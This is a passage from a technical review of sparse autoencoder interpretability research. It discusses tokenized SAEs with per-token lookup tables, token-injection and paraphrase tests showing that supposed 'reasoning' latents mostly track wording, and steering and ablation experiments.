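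The artificial task may also be harder than the real one, because random directions overlap much more in 100 dimensions than in 2,304. Overlap with the 19 other active directions adds noise about 0.4 times as strong as a direction's own signal. With 160 random directions active in Gemma's residual stream, that ratio would be below 0.3. The 7–9% is therefore not an estimate of how much a real SAE recovers.

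### Frozen dictionaries and token latents

A frozen dictionary still takes a trained model's activations as input, so it has access to everything the model has learned about syntax, topic or meaning. With a frozen or soft-frozen decoder, the encoder can learn to fire on any of this information. The interpretability score depends only on when a latent fires, so a random decoder direction doesn't necessarily lower it much.

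A frozen encoder can't learn what activates its latents, but even a random projection of a trained model's activations can correspond to something meaningful. If the activations for texts about deadlines lie close together, some of the 73,728 random projections will be unusually large for those texts. Likewise, if the activations for one word lie close together, other projections will be unusually large for that word, and the score could be high in either case.

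The best-scoring latents that Korznikov and colleagues describe from the soft-frozen and frozen-encoder versions include one for "time-related expressions indicating future events and deadlines" and another for words expressing kindness. Neither description fits a single-token latent, but a list of typical words might be enough to predict where each latent fires.

To find out how many latents in a frozen dictionary encode tokens, one would have to measure their token distribution entropy or check whether each one fires whenever its top token occurs. Also training frozen dictionaries on a random transformer would help separate the model's contribution from the SAE's. If interpretability scores stayed high there but entropy fell, the broader latents would probably come from the trained model, since the frozen part of the dictionary would be equally random in both cases.

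## Tokenized SAEs: giving each token its own vector

Dooms and Wilhelm gave the SAE token information directly, rather than limiting what it can learn by freezing its dictionary. Their tokenized SAE looks up the current token in a table and adds that token's own vector to the reconstruction, so the latents no longer have to supply it. If SAEs form token latents because representing tokens is an easy way to reduce error, most of those latents should disappear.

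### How the lookup table works

The encoder $f(x)$ is the same as in an ordinary SAE, and the decoder has one extra term:

$$ \hat{x} = W_d\, f(x) + b_d + \tau_t$$

Here $t$ is the current token and $\tau_t$ is its row in the table, which has one learned vector for each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. The same term works with TopK or any other activation function. Training and reconstruction require the table, but finding which latents fire on a text does not. SAE training usually shuffles activations in a large buffer and discards the tokens they came from, so training a tokenized SAE requires storing the tokens as well.

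Suppose the activation at " recipe" in "her grandmother's recipe for apple pie" is the offset $b_d$ plus three perpendicular vectors: one of length 8 for the token, one of length 3 for text about cooking, and one of length 2 for text about family. If an ordinary SAE reconstructs only the offset, its squared error is 64 + 9 + 4 = 77. A single latent for " recipe" can reduce that error by 64, so it is very useful for reconstruction.

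Now add the table. For any given set of latents, the row that minimises squared error is the average of what they leave unexplained wherever the token occurs:

$$\tau_t = \mathbb{E}\big[\,x - b_d - W_d f(x) \;\big|\; \text{current token} = t\,\big]$$

If the latents contributed nothing and the activations at " recipe" averaged (7, 2, 0), the row would converge to that average. In the phrase about the grandmother, the latents would then have to reconstruct only (1, 1, 2), which has a squared length of 6. A latent for " recipe" could reduce that squared length by at most 1, while a latent for family could reduce it by 4.

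The row for "recipe" also partly represents cooking, because most texts that use the word are about cooking. In "a recipe for disaster", the table would add an unwanted cooking component, and the latents would have to cancel it. Since activations can't be negative, canceling it requires a latent whose direction points away from cooking. In real training, the latents and the table adjust to each other, so a general cooking latent might supply the cooking component in all cooking texts, leaving the row closer to representing the token alone. But the objective doesn't require this, and a row can include whatever usually accompanies its token.

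### Starting values and learning rates

Each row starts from the token's unigram residual $r_t$, the activation that the model produces when it reads only a start marker and then $t$. Dooms and Wilhelm found that it helps to divide the work between table and latents from the beginning. They set

$$\tau_t = \alpha\, r_t, \qquad W_e = (1-\alpha)\, W_d^{\top}$$

An encoder that is the transpose of the decoder gives a rough copy of the input, so the factor $1-\alpha$ stops the latents from reconstructing what the table already provides. Setting $\alpha = 0.5$ worked well in all the experiments.

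During training they tracked the balance with

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\tau_t \cdot r_t}{\|r_t\|^2}$$

averaged over tokens. It ended at about 0.6 in the middle layers of GPT-2 small and 0.5 in the later ones, and between 0.4 and 0.45 in Pythia-1.4B. However, the outcome depended on the starting point. A run that started at 0 could end near 0.3, while one that started at 0.3 rose towards 0.5 and reached a lower loss. Training doesn't reliably find the best table on its own.

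Unigram residuals contain a large constant part that all activations at a layer share, as well as a part specific to the token. Because $b_d$ can also supply the constant part, $\hat\alpha$ can't be read as the token's share of the activation. A value of 0.5 could mean that the table supplies most of the token-specific part and little of the constant part.

The table also needs a higher learning rate, because training adjusts a row only when its token occurs. With 30 of 12,288 latents active at a time, the average latent fires at 0.24% of positions, while the average token occurs at 0.002%, so the average latent gets about 120 times as many updates as the average row. Dooms and Wilhelm reason that the ratio is $k$, the number of latents active at a time, which would be right if there were as many latents as tokens in the vocabulary. They chose a rate of 0.01 for the table by experiment, 100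 times the rate for the rest of the SAE.

### Why the start marker matters

One could also get a vector for each token by running the model on that token alone. This works badly because, in many transformers, the activation at the first position has a few enormous coordinates and is almost the same whichever token is there, so it contains little information about the token.

In GPT-2, these outliers account for most of the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a single direction accounts for 96.66% of the variance across about 9,800 positions, but only 3.89% when the first position of each text is left out. In Pythia-1.4B, leaving out the first position lowers the share only from 95.65% to 91.60%, so something other than the first position must dominate the variance there. A start marker may therefore solve less of the problem in Pythia than in GPT-2.

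Putting the marker in front moves the token to the second position. On 50 long texts, the resulting vectors matched real activations much better than vectors from the token alone, in GPT-2 and in other models. But vectors from the marker followed by a fixed, unrelated word ("Plugin" in GPT-2) also matched much better, even though they contain no information about the right token. Much of the improvement in cosine similarity must therefore come from avoiding the first position rather than from representing the token better.

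The choice of starting vector still affects the finished SAE. Among six kinds tried for GPT-2, all those that used two tokens led to lower reconstruction error than the token alone. Dooms and Wilhelm also considered starting each row at the token's average activation in ordinary text, which is the value the row would learn if the latents contributed nothing. They chose unigram residuals because they expected these to contain less noise, but did not compare the two options rigorously.

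### Reconstruction and training speed

Dooms and Wilhelm compared several types of SAE on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with and without a table of token vectors. Each SAE had 12,288 latents and was trained on about 300 million tokens. The tokenized SAEs reconstructed activations as well as the ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active latents, for example 30 instead of 40.

This count leaves out the table's own contribution. Specifying one of 50,257 tokens takes at most 15.6 bits, and specifying one of 12,288 latents takes 13.6 bits, so it seems fair to count the table as one more active latent. Even then, the tokenized SAE uses 31 active latents instead of 40, a saving of more than 22%. Its advantage at very low numbers of active latents follows largely from the design, because with no latents active, an ordinary SAE outputs the same vector everywhere, whereas a tokenized SAE still outputs a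 reasonable guess for each token.

The gain in training speed is larger. For each of layers 5 to 11 of GPT-2 small, Dooms and Wilhelm trained a tokenized and an ordinary TopK SAE with 30 active latents on about 250 million tokens. At every layer, the tokenized SAE reached the ordinary SAE's final values for reconstruction error and added loss 6 to 10 times sooner. The table lengthens training by only 3–5%, so the saving in training time is nearly as large.

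Some of this speed may come from the starting values. The table starts with 50,257 vectors taken from the model, while the ordinary SAE starts without them. A fairer test of speed would initialise some of the ordinary SAE's latents at unigram residuals, but Dooms and Wilhelm don't report one. They do report that the tokenized SAE did better for every value of $\alpha$, so the starting vectors probably don't explain all of the speedup.

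They also tried a larger model, Pythia-1.4B, with 50 active latents. The added loss, as a fraction of the intact model's loss, was:

| Layer | TopK SAE | Tokenized TopK SAE | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.076 | 0.045 | 41% |
| 16 | 0.081 | 0.055 | 32% |
| 20 | 0.155 | 0.121 | 22% |

The absolute reduction is about 0.03 at each layer, but this is a smaller share of the total in deeper layers. Dooms and Wilhelm only had enough compute to train on 70 million tokens, less than a quarter of what they used for GPT-2, and they describe these SAEs as undertrained. Stopping early favours whichever method learns faster. They say the ordinary SAEs showed no sign of catching up, but they are judging from the training curves, and a full run would be needed to confirm it.

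### The request for a baseline of equal size

For GPT-2 small, the table has 50,257 × 768 parameters, or 38.6 million, about twice the 18.9 million in the SAE's encoder and decoder together. The main comparison is therefore between an SAE with 18.9 million parameters and one with 57.5 million, and larger dictionaries generally reconstruct better. An ordinary SAE with 57.5 million parameters could have about 37,400 latents instead of 12,288.

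In *All of tdooms's Comments + Replies*, a page of Dooms's exchanges on the forum LessWrong, Logan Riggs proposes a fairer test. It would compare an ordinary SAE with about 56,000 latents, 30 of them active, to a tokenized SAE with about 6,000 latents, 29 of them active, and a table of 50,000 rows. Both would train on 300 million tokens. If the tokenized SAE won, Riggs would consider that a solid argument for using it. If the two tied, the tokenized SAE would still be faster to train and would provide 50,000 vectors whose triggers are known. If it lost, one fixed vector per token would be a poor assumption to build in, since an ordinary SAE can combine latents freely and share them between tokens.

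Dooms called this "a completely fair suggestion" and said he would look into it. He also objected that a table row is either present or absent, while an ordinary latent can vary in strength, so the two aren't fully equivalent. Neither his paper with Wilhelm nor his forum comments as tdooms report the result of such a run.

He did report something close to it. At 30 active latents, a tokenized SAE with 6,144 latents reconstructed activations better than an ordinary SAE with 49,152. The tokenized SAE had 56,401 vectors including its table rows, slightly more than the ordinary SAE. But it had only 48 million parameters, compared with 75.5 million, because table rows need no encoder. Size alone therefore can't explain the result. The weakness is again the short training, since the runs used 130 million tokens and the ordinary SAE was improving slightly faster near the end.

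### Tables that never learned

According to the caption of the paper's main GPT-2 comparison, the tokenized version of the standard SAE never learned its table because of human error. The comparison of dictionary sizes had a similar bug, and Dooms called the affected SAEs quite suboptimal. His claim about the 6,144-latent SAE is based on a separate run with a working table.

The problem may be wider. According to a comment in the forum discussion, the released files for three sets of experiments, including the sparsity comparison, all have tables fixed at twice the unigram residual. That is too large, since training tends to bring the rows to about half the residual. If an activation were close to $r_t$ and the table added $2r_t$, the latents would have to subtract a whole token vector. The paper's caption mentions only one failed run, so Dooms and Wilhelm may have retrained the others. If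 they didn't, the 25% saving comes from untrained tables, and trained ones would probably do better. The layer-by-layer SAEs used for the speed figures do have trained tables.

Another defect of tokenized SAEs is dead latents, which never fire. In layers 5 to 10, between 10% and 50% of the latents were dead, and the share fell with depth. At worst, the tokenized SAEs had twice as many dead latents as ordinary TopK SAEs. Dooms and Wilhelm did not find the cause or try the known remedies.

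### Whether token latents disappear

Dooms and Wilhelm repeated their bare-token test on the tokenized SAEs from the GPT-2 comparison to see how the table affected the latents. In each SAE, fewer than 5% of latents fired strongly on any single token. In RES-JB, the public dictionary, 76% of the layer-8 latents activate on at least one token.

The two percentages may not be comparable. "Strongly" means an activation above 5, but the scale of activations can differ between SAEs. If every activation were half as large and every decoder direction twice as long, the reconstructions would be identical but fewer latents would pass the threshold. A tokenized SAE starts with its encoder scaled down by half, so smaller activations could account for part of the drop. Dead latents reduce the percentage further if the total includes them.

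Two other tests depend much less on scale, and both compare SAEs that differ only in whether they have the table. In the first, the encoder weights of tokenized latents had much lower cosine similarity to unigram residuals than those of ordinary TopK latents. In the second, Dooms and Wilhelm repeated their test of how much context a latent needs, and found that fewer tokenized latents needed only the final token and more needed three or more tokens.

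The decline in token latents is therefore probably real, although 5% is an uncertain estimate of what remains. The decline supports the view that token latents form because they help reconstruct something present in the activations. Sun and colleagues reached the same conclusion about latents that fire unusually often.

In a smaller study, Dooms and Wilhelm rated 20 latents from each of five layer-8 SAEs for complexity and consistency, without knowing which SAE each latent came from. The complexity scale ran from 1 (a single token) to 5 (deep semantics), and the consistency scale from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (no exceptions).

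| SAE | Complexity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Standard, tokenized | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| TopK | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| TopK, tokenized | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| RES-JB (no table) | 2.5 | 4.1 |

They advise caution because the sample is small. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.2, the difference between two averages of 20 ratings each would have a standard error of nearly 0.4. The rise from 1.7 to 3.0 would then be unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between 2.5 and 3.0 could easily be.

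RES-JB, an ordinary SAE with twice as many latents, scored far above both of the ordinary SAEs that Dooms and Wilhelm trained themselves. Some of the apparent benefit of the token lookup table may therefore reflect weak baselines. If the tokenized standard SAE is the one whose lookup table did not change during training, a fixed set of token vectors was enough to raise the complexity rating from 1.1 to 2.9.

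A latent can get a higher rating without representing anything abstract, since many of the remaining latents respond to short phrases such as "shown that" and "found that".

### The encoder still reads the token

The tokenized SAE has an asymmetry. Its latents only have to reconstruct what the table leaves over, but the encoder receives the whole activation, token included. A commenter on the forum post proposed subtracting the row first:

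$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d - \tau_t) + b_e\big)$$

The encoder would then receive exactly what the latents have to reconstruct. In the original design, the encoder has to learn to ignore the token's vector, and it can't always do so. Each latent computes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, and the token's vector adds a different amount to that sum for every token, so the latent's single offset can't cancel them all. If the vector for " recipe" points partly towards cooking, a latent for cooking text may fire at " recipe" even in an article about politics. The table can learn to subtract what the latent wrongly adds, so the reconstruction needn't get worse, but the latent still fires because of the token.

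Dooms replied that the full activation might help the encoder predict its latents, and that the idea was worth trying. Dooms and Wilhelm had already tried a more drastic change, removing the unigram directions from the encoder completely. In their example, a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge normally fires on " Golden", " Gate" and " Bridge", each time in combination with the preceding text. Without the unigram directions, such latents tended not to fire on those words, which made the latents harder to interpret.

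The bridge latent plausibly needs both the current token, " Bridge", and some trace of " Golden Gate" that the activation carries from earlier tokens. Without the current token, the encoder has to recognise the landmark from the trace alone. Removing token information from the encoder's input therefore damages more than token latents, because a latent that depends on context can also need the current token. Subtracting $\tau_t$ would be milder, since it removes only an average vector and leaves any other information in the activation. Dooms and Wilhelm don't report a result for that version.

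### Removed or only moved

The table changes which part of the SAE represents token information. The language model itself is unchanged, so its activations contain as much token information as before, and later layers can use all of it.

The learned table can usually identify a prompt's last token from its activation. Dooms and Wilhelm took activations from the ends of 128-token prompts and searched the table for the row with the highest cosine similarity to each. That row belonged to the exact last token for 98% of prompts at layer 5 and 88% at layer 10. With unigram residuals in place of the learned rows, accuracy was 77% and 35%. The learned rows still resemble the residuals they started from, with a median cosine similarity of 0.91, so fairly small adjustments made them much better at distinguishing tokens.

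Describing the dictionary without the table therefore understates how much of it is devoted to tokens. A tokenized SAE for GPT-2 has over 50,000 token vectors, four times its number of latents. Its 5% and RES-JB's 76% are shares of latents only, so they can't be used to compare how much of each reconstruction comes from tokens.

Moving the information still has practical advantages. Dooms and Wilhelm point out that each row is triggered only by its own token, so nobody has to work out what triggers it. Researchers who trace how one part of a model affects another could treat the table as an embedding table for a middle layer. Riggs agreed but cautioned that similar tokens have similar rows, with a median cosine similarity of 0.89 between a row and its nearest neighbour. If a later latent reads from the row for " 9", and all the number tokens have nearly the same row, the latent is reading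 a general number direction and not the digit nine.

Dooms and Wilhelm also expect the table to reduce the number of latents that represent a token in a particular context, such as "the" in mathematical text, but they have not studied this. The outcome should depend on how context changes the activation. If mathematical text shifts every token's activation in the same way, one latent for mathematics can add that shift to whichever row the table supplies. If it shifts " the" differently from other tokens, the SAE still needs a separate latent for " the" in mathematical text.

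### Later work and newer models

No one appears to have published an independent replication of tokenized SAEs or trained one on a model from 2025 or 2026. The published results cover only the residual stream of two older models, the larger with 1.4 billion parameters. Dooms and Wilhelm acknowledge that the method may not work for SAEs on the outputs of attention or feed-forward layers, which don't automatically carry the token's embedding.

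The table would also take more memory for models with larger vocabularies. For Gemma-2-2B, with about 256,000 tokens and 2,304 dimensions, it would hold about 590 million numbers, nearly eight times as many as an SAE with 16,384 latents. Dooms and Wilhelm suggest keeping rows only for the most common tokens. They also propose extending the table to n-grams, though it would have room only for frequent pairs. This could help with the many latents that reconstruct common pairs of tokens, because a table of single tokens can supply only part of what distinguishes one pair from another.

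Newer methods address the same problem by changing other parts of the SAE. *VASAE* (2026) keeps a learnable dictionary but anchors its directions to token embeddings, so that each latent is named after a token. It reconstructs activations about as well as a standard SAE in both model families it covers. A stricter baseline in the same paper uses the exact token embeddings as a fixed decoder, with 32 active latents, and performs much worse. Even in combination, token embeddings alone are therefore a poor dictionary for later activations. A tokenized SAE avoids this restriction because its token vectors can change during training and its latents can point in any direction.

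Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, use the order of the text by encouraging some latents to stay similar from one token to the next. *Beyond Token Scale* objects that such an SAE still has to reproduce each token's activation, and proposes encoding longer spans of text instead. The same objection applies to a tokenized SAE, although its table of token vectors does much of the reconstruction.

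*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) goes further and trains an ordinary SAE on activations averaged over a whole span, such as one speaker's turn in a conversation. This reduces 266 million tokens to about 1.58 million averages, or roughly 170 tokens per average. If the token-specific parts were unrelated vectors of equal length, averaging 170 of them would shrink them to about a thirteenth of their original length, while anything constant across the turn would keep its full strength. The parts specific to frequent words such as "the" would shrink less, because the average includes the same vector many times. Averaging also loses resolution, because each latent describes the whole turn, whereas a tokenized SAE still assigns its latents to individual positions.

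## Token injection and paraphrase tests on supposed reasoning latents

A tokenized SAE shows what latents learn when they no longer have to supply the token. Researchers can also test existing latents that have ambitious labels by checking whether a few words are enough to activate them. Ma and colleagues did this in an ICML 2026 paper, using latents that seem to respond to reasoning. The claim that a latent tracks reasoning is among the most ambitious made about SAEs. Such a latent is also especially easy to confuse with one that detects vocabulary, because written reasoning is full of stock words such as "wait", "so" and "first".

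### The claims about reasoning latents

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, studied models such as DeepSeek-R1, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. They hypothesised that words associated with human reasoning mark moments of reasoning inside the model, and designed a metric, ReasonScore, to find the latents active at those moments. They interpreted these latents as representing uncertainty, exploratory thinking and reflection. In the version published in 2026, they report that amplifying the latents improved benchmark performance by 2.2% and made reasoning traces 20.5% longer. They also found the latents only in models with reasoning abilities.

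In *Resa*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) say that some latents must correspond to "fundamental building blocks of reasoning", and they use SAEs to transfer reasoning abilities into small models. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein report a causal test on Pythia models. Copying a few latents from a run with a chain of thought into a run without one made the correct answers to school mathematics problems more probable.

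A latent for the word "wait" could produce several of these results. It would be active whenever a model reconsiders a step, and it might appear only in models that often write "wait". Amplifying it could also raise accuracy. Ma and colleagues cite work by Muennighoff and colleagues, who improved a model's results on competition mathematics by inserting "wait" in place of the token that ends its thinking.

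### How the candidates are chosen

Ma and colleagues ran 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 ordinary texts, each cut to 64 tokens, through each model. The reasoning texts came from either s1K-1.1, which contains hard mathematics problems with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini, or General Inquiry, which contains step-by-step answers to questions on many subjects. The ordinary texts came from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and academic writing.

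For each latent, they recorded the highest activation in each text and compared the two groups using Cohen's $d$, the difference between the means in units of the pooled standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar a_{\text{ordinary}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

They kept the 100 latents with the largest $d$, or fewer if not enough latents passed their minimum thresholds.

Suppose a latent activates with strength 10 on every " Wait" and on nothing else. If 40% of the reasoning texts and 2% of the ordinary texts contain the word, the latent's mean activations on the two sets are 4 and 0.2, the pooled standard deviation is about 3.6, and $d$ is about 1.06. This latent would be a strong candidate, since the average $d$ among the selected latents was mostly between 0.6 and 1.0.

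Even the selected latents are poor detectors of reasoning text. In one set with an average $d$ of 0.83, the average AUROC was 0.667, so a typical candidate ranked a reasoning text above an ordinary one only about two times in three. The two datasets also produced mostly different candidates. In each of the six Gemma-3 layers tested, the two lists of 100 latents had between 11 and 32 in common. Fewer than one shared latent would be expected by chance, but a latent for reasoning in general should be on both lists.

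The 64-token limit probably influenced the selection as well. Solutions to hard problems usually run much longer, so the excerpts mostly show their openings, which restate the problem or give a plan. A latent that responds when the model finds a mistake would have little chance to fire. The models were also reading solutions written by other models, without the question. The selection could therefore have missed a latent that is active only while a model works on a problem itself.

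### How the injection works

For each candidate, Ma and colleagues ranked tokens by the latent's average activation on them in the reasoning texts. They did the same for bigrams that occurred at least three times and trigrams that occurred at least twice. They then added some of the top-ranked items to 500 ordinary texts, in eight ways:

- Four methods use three of the top ten tokens. They put the tokens at the start, scatter them through the text, substitute them for random words, or insert them as a list with commas.
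- Two methods insert either two of the top 20 bigrams or one of the top ten trigrams at random positions.
- The other two insert tokens together with the words that often precede them.

They calculated $d$ again, this time between the altered and unaltered ordinary texts, and classified each latent by the largest of its eight values:

| Class | Largest $d$ | Significance required |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | $p < 0.01$ |
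| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | $p < 0.01$ |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | $p < 0.05$ |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2, or not significant | – |

After injection, every text contains " Wait", so the example latent reaches 10 in all of them. The mean rises from 0.2 to 10, and $d$ is about 10, far above the threshold for the token-driven class.

A second latent might fire on " Wait" only when the preceding text is a derivation. Ordinary texts rarely contain derivations, so inserting the word into them would have almost no effect on the latent, and Ma and colleagues would class it as context-dependent.

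### How many latents respond to injection

Ma and colleagues report that 45–90% of candidates respond to injection across 22 configurations, each a combination of model, layer, dataset and ranking method. This range counts all three token-driven classes and holds only for the 14 configurations in their main table, which cover two sizes of Gemma-3 and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. In that table, 23–66% of candidates are token-driven in the strict sense, and in one configuration 55% are context-dependent.

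The other eight configurations range from 43% to 96%:

| Model | Reasoning texts | Token-driven | Partially | Weakly | Context-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 37% | 18% | 28% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | General | 26% | 17% | 24% | 33% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Mathematics | 8% | 9% | 29% | 54% |
| Gemma-2-9B | General | 6% | 4% | 33% | 57% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Mathematics | 2% | 18% | 36% | 44% |
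| Gemma-2-2B | General | 1% | 7% | 35% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-4B, ranked by AUROC | Mathematics | 59% | 18% | 18% | 5% |
| Gemma-3-4B, ranked by firing frequency | Mathematics | 65% | 14% | 17% | 4% |

Most of the latents that respond in the two Gemma-2 models respond only weakly, so adding the three classes together makes these models look much closer to Gemma-3 than they are.

Results for individual configurations also changed between versions of the paper. An earlier version reported 59–94% across 20 configurations. For the mathematics texts, the average $d$ fell from 0.87 to 0.54 in layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B in the later version, and rose from 0.75 to 1.47 in layer 27 of Gemma-3-4B. In both versions, most candidates respond to injection in most configurations, but the figure for any one model and layer is uncertain.

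These percentages, like the concentration figures from the same candidates, don't apply to a whole dictionary. Reasoning text and web text differ in vocabulary, so choosing the latents that best separate them is likely to favour latents that respond to particular words.

### What the effect sizes mean

With 500 texts per group, taking the largest of eight effects is unlikely to produce a positive result by chance. If injection had no effect on a latent, the chance that any of the eight values would reach 0.2 is below 1%. The low thresholds are a more serious problem. Suppose a latent is either inactive or fires with strength 10, and it fires in 2% of unaltered texts. It counts as weakly token-driven if it fires in 6% of the altered texts, and as token-driven if it fires in about 30%. It could therefore stay inactive in about 70% of the texts containing its injected top tokens and still be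 in the strictest class, even though something other than those tokens must determine when it fires.

The measure can also understate token dependence. If a latent fires on every occurrence of a word that 80% of ordinary texts contain, injection can affect only the remaining 20%. The latent's $d$ would be about 0.7, and Ma and colleagues would call it partially token-driven even though it depends only on the token.

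In one configuration, inserting the tokens at the start of the text had the largest effect for about 70% of latents. Ma and colleagues conclude that a token's presence alone is usually enough to activate a latent. But a token at the start has almost no context before it, so this result, like the bare-token test, is weak evidence about how a latent responds to the same token in the middle of a paragraph. Ma and colleagues also compared the altered texts only with unaltered ones. Inserting three unrelated tokens would have shown how much of the effect comes from disrupting the text.

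They also compared the strength of activation in layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B on the mathematics texts:

| Text | Mean activation | Median activation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 416.5 | 26.2 |
| Ordinary, after injection | 549.8 | 68.5 |
| Reasoning | 558.3 | 144.2 |

Ma and colleagues say that injection raises activation to the level seen on reasoning text. Injection does close 94% of the gap in mean activation, but a few latents with very large activations dominate the means. Median activation moves only 36% of the way. So for a typical candidate in this configuration, the injected words account for part of the response to reasoning text, and something else in that text accounts for the rest.

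Even if injecting the word "wait" fully activates a latent, the latent might represent either the word itself or the writer's reconsideration, which the model infers from the word. Telling these apart requires text that expresses the same reconsideration in other words.

### Concentration on a few tokens

Ma and colleagues also measured how much of each latent's activation falls on its 30 strongest tokens. In Gemma-3-12B, this share is higher in early and late layers than in middle ones, which they attribute to early layers processing individual words and late layers preparing the next token. Heap and colleagues found that token distribution entropy in trained Pythia models rose from layer to layer, so the return to token dependence in late layers may not occur in all models.

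Ma and colleagues tested middle-to-late layers because of this profile, which made a latent for reasoning seem most likely there. Their injection results are therefore more informative than results from early layers, where a high rate of token dependence would be unsurprising.

However, concentration and injection give conflicting results about which candidates depend most on tokens. Average concentration was lower for candidates chosen on the mathematics texts (0.40–0.57) than for those chosen on the general texts (0.62–0.71), but injection had larger effects on the mathematics candidates (average $d$ of 1.15, compared with 0.80). Across the 14 main configurations, the correlation between concentration and injection effect is about −0.5.

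The general texts may be more repetitive. Many of the printed examples contain "First, I need to" or "To tackle this effectively", so a latent's activation can be concentrated on a few tokens regardless of what makes it fire. One latent in Gemma-3-4B fires on the "I" in "First, I need to". Nearly all its activation could be on that token, but adding "I" to a random web page does not activate it.

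### Counterexamples written by a language model

Latents that did not respond to injection went on to a second test. Ma and colleagues sampled up to 20 per configuration and gave Gemini 3 Pro each latent's top tokens and strongest examples. Gemini proposed a pattern that the latent might detect, then wrote two kinds of text to break the link with reasoning:

- Text without reasoning that contains the pattern. It counts as a false positive if the latent exceeds half its maximum activation on the reasoning texts.
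- A paraphrase of a reasoning text that avoids the pattern. It counts as a false negative if the latent stays below 5% of that maximum.

Gemini wrote five examples of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped once it had three valid ones of each. It then gave a final verdict.

To test the latent that responds to " Wait" only after a derivation, Gemini might write travel directions that include "Wait, the bus leaves at six" and reword a correction as "checking that step again shows a sign error". If the latent activated on the directions but not on the reworded correction, it would be tied to the word and its surroundings rather than to correcting a mistake.

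None of 248 latents met the criteria for a genuine reasoning latent. A latent had to fire reliably on reasoning in many domains, ignore text that merely sounds like reasoning, and keep firing when the same reasoning was put in different words. In one clear failure, a latent that detects the phrase "First, I need to" reached an activation of about 677 both on text planning how to solve a sum about marbles and on text about wiping a table. It did not fire on a paraphrase that solved the same sum without the phrase.

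The criteria are strict, because a latent fails after only three errors of each kind. Even a latent that handled 90% of the adversarial texts correctly would fail about four times in five over ten rounds, in which Gemini would write up to 50 texts of each kind. But the actual latents did much worse. Of the 153 latents for which Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds, 31% failed in the first round, which requires at least three errors in five texts of each kind, and another 44% failed in the second.

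Some of the counterexamples are questionable. Ma and colleagues define reasoning to include deliberate planning, yet one "non-reasoning" text describes a character working out how to escape through a ventilation shaft before the guards return, and another describes someone working out whether a car's tyres need air. A latent that fires on these texts may be responding to planning. Some paraphrases also remove the reasoning along with the phrase. One turns a passage about how to answer a question into a plain statement that machine learning benefits healthcare.

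Other counterexamples are harder to dismiss. One latent fires on words such as "break down", "categorize" and "thoroughly", even in a notice about a software update. It does not fire on a plan to split a big task into smaller bits, which keeps the idea of dividing up a problem, so it appears to track formal vocabulary.

These results are strong evidence against labelling the latents "reasoning", but they don't show that the latents encode only tokens. A latent that fires on "I" after "First," but not on other uses of "I" needs information from earlier positions. Gemini's descriptions of other latents refer to first-person planning, formal academic style and words that order steps. Some of these latents respond to short phrases that are still longer than the injected trigrams, while others may depend on broader features of style.

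Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning may be spread over many latents, which testing one latent at a time can't detect. A different kind of SAE might also do better. In slides for ICML 2026, Yang describes one that encodes whole reasoning steps instead of single tokens, and reports that its latents can help weight the votes when a model produces several answers. These latents could be useful and still reflect wording, so they would need the same paraphrase test.

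### Steering with the top candidates

In a small supplementary experiment, Ma and colleagues amplified each of the three top-ranked latents in layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B. They added the latent's decoder direction to the residual stream at twice its highest activation on the reasoning texts. They then tested the model on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions:

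| Amplified latent | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The abstract of the earlier version reports "minimal changes or slight degradations", which is accurate for only one of the three latents, 578. Amplifying latent 1053 cut the GPQA score by nearly two thirds, to 13.6%. Guessing would score about 25%, since GPQA questions have four options, so the model was probably often failing to give a usable answer.

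The table is weak evidence about reasoning in either direction. The added vector is twice as strong as the latent's highest activation in the reasoning texts, and a change that large could disrupt the model whatever the latent represents, so the drop doesn't show that the model uses latent 1053 to reason. It also doesn't refute the gains that Galichin and colleagues report, because Ma and colleagues tested different latents in a different model, at only one strength.

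Steering can also succeed with latents that are tied to words. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) first selects latents that make the keywords of a reasoning strategy more likely, which rules out over 99% of the dictionary, and then ranks the rest by how well they control the model. Steering with the selected latents redirected models from wrong approaches to correct ones, raising accuracy by 7 percentage points. If a model continues differently after writing "wait", a latent that promotes the word can change its answer without representing reconsideration. Ma and colleagues similarly caution that steering results do not reliably show what a latent encodes. Their experiment also lacks a comparison with a random direction of the same length, which would show how much of the damage is specific to these latents.

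## Ablation: does the model use its token latents?

Amplifying a latent, as in the steering experiments, can push a model into a state it never reaches on ordinary text. Ablation removes only what the latent was already contributing, so it is a better guide to what the model normally relies on. It could also show that a token latent is useful to the model, because later layers might depend on a latent that only registers the current word.

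### Why a model needs to know its current token

The token " for" often follows " recipe", and a model needs information about the current token to predict this. Attention needs the same information to repeat a name from earlier in a text, because it can find the name only if the vector at that position still encodes which token is there.

Someone debugging a text parser would treat the variable that holds the current character as a real part of the program, even though it is simple. Similarly, a latent for the token " recipe" can be a real variable of the model, even if an untrained network has a similar latent.

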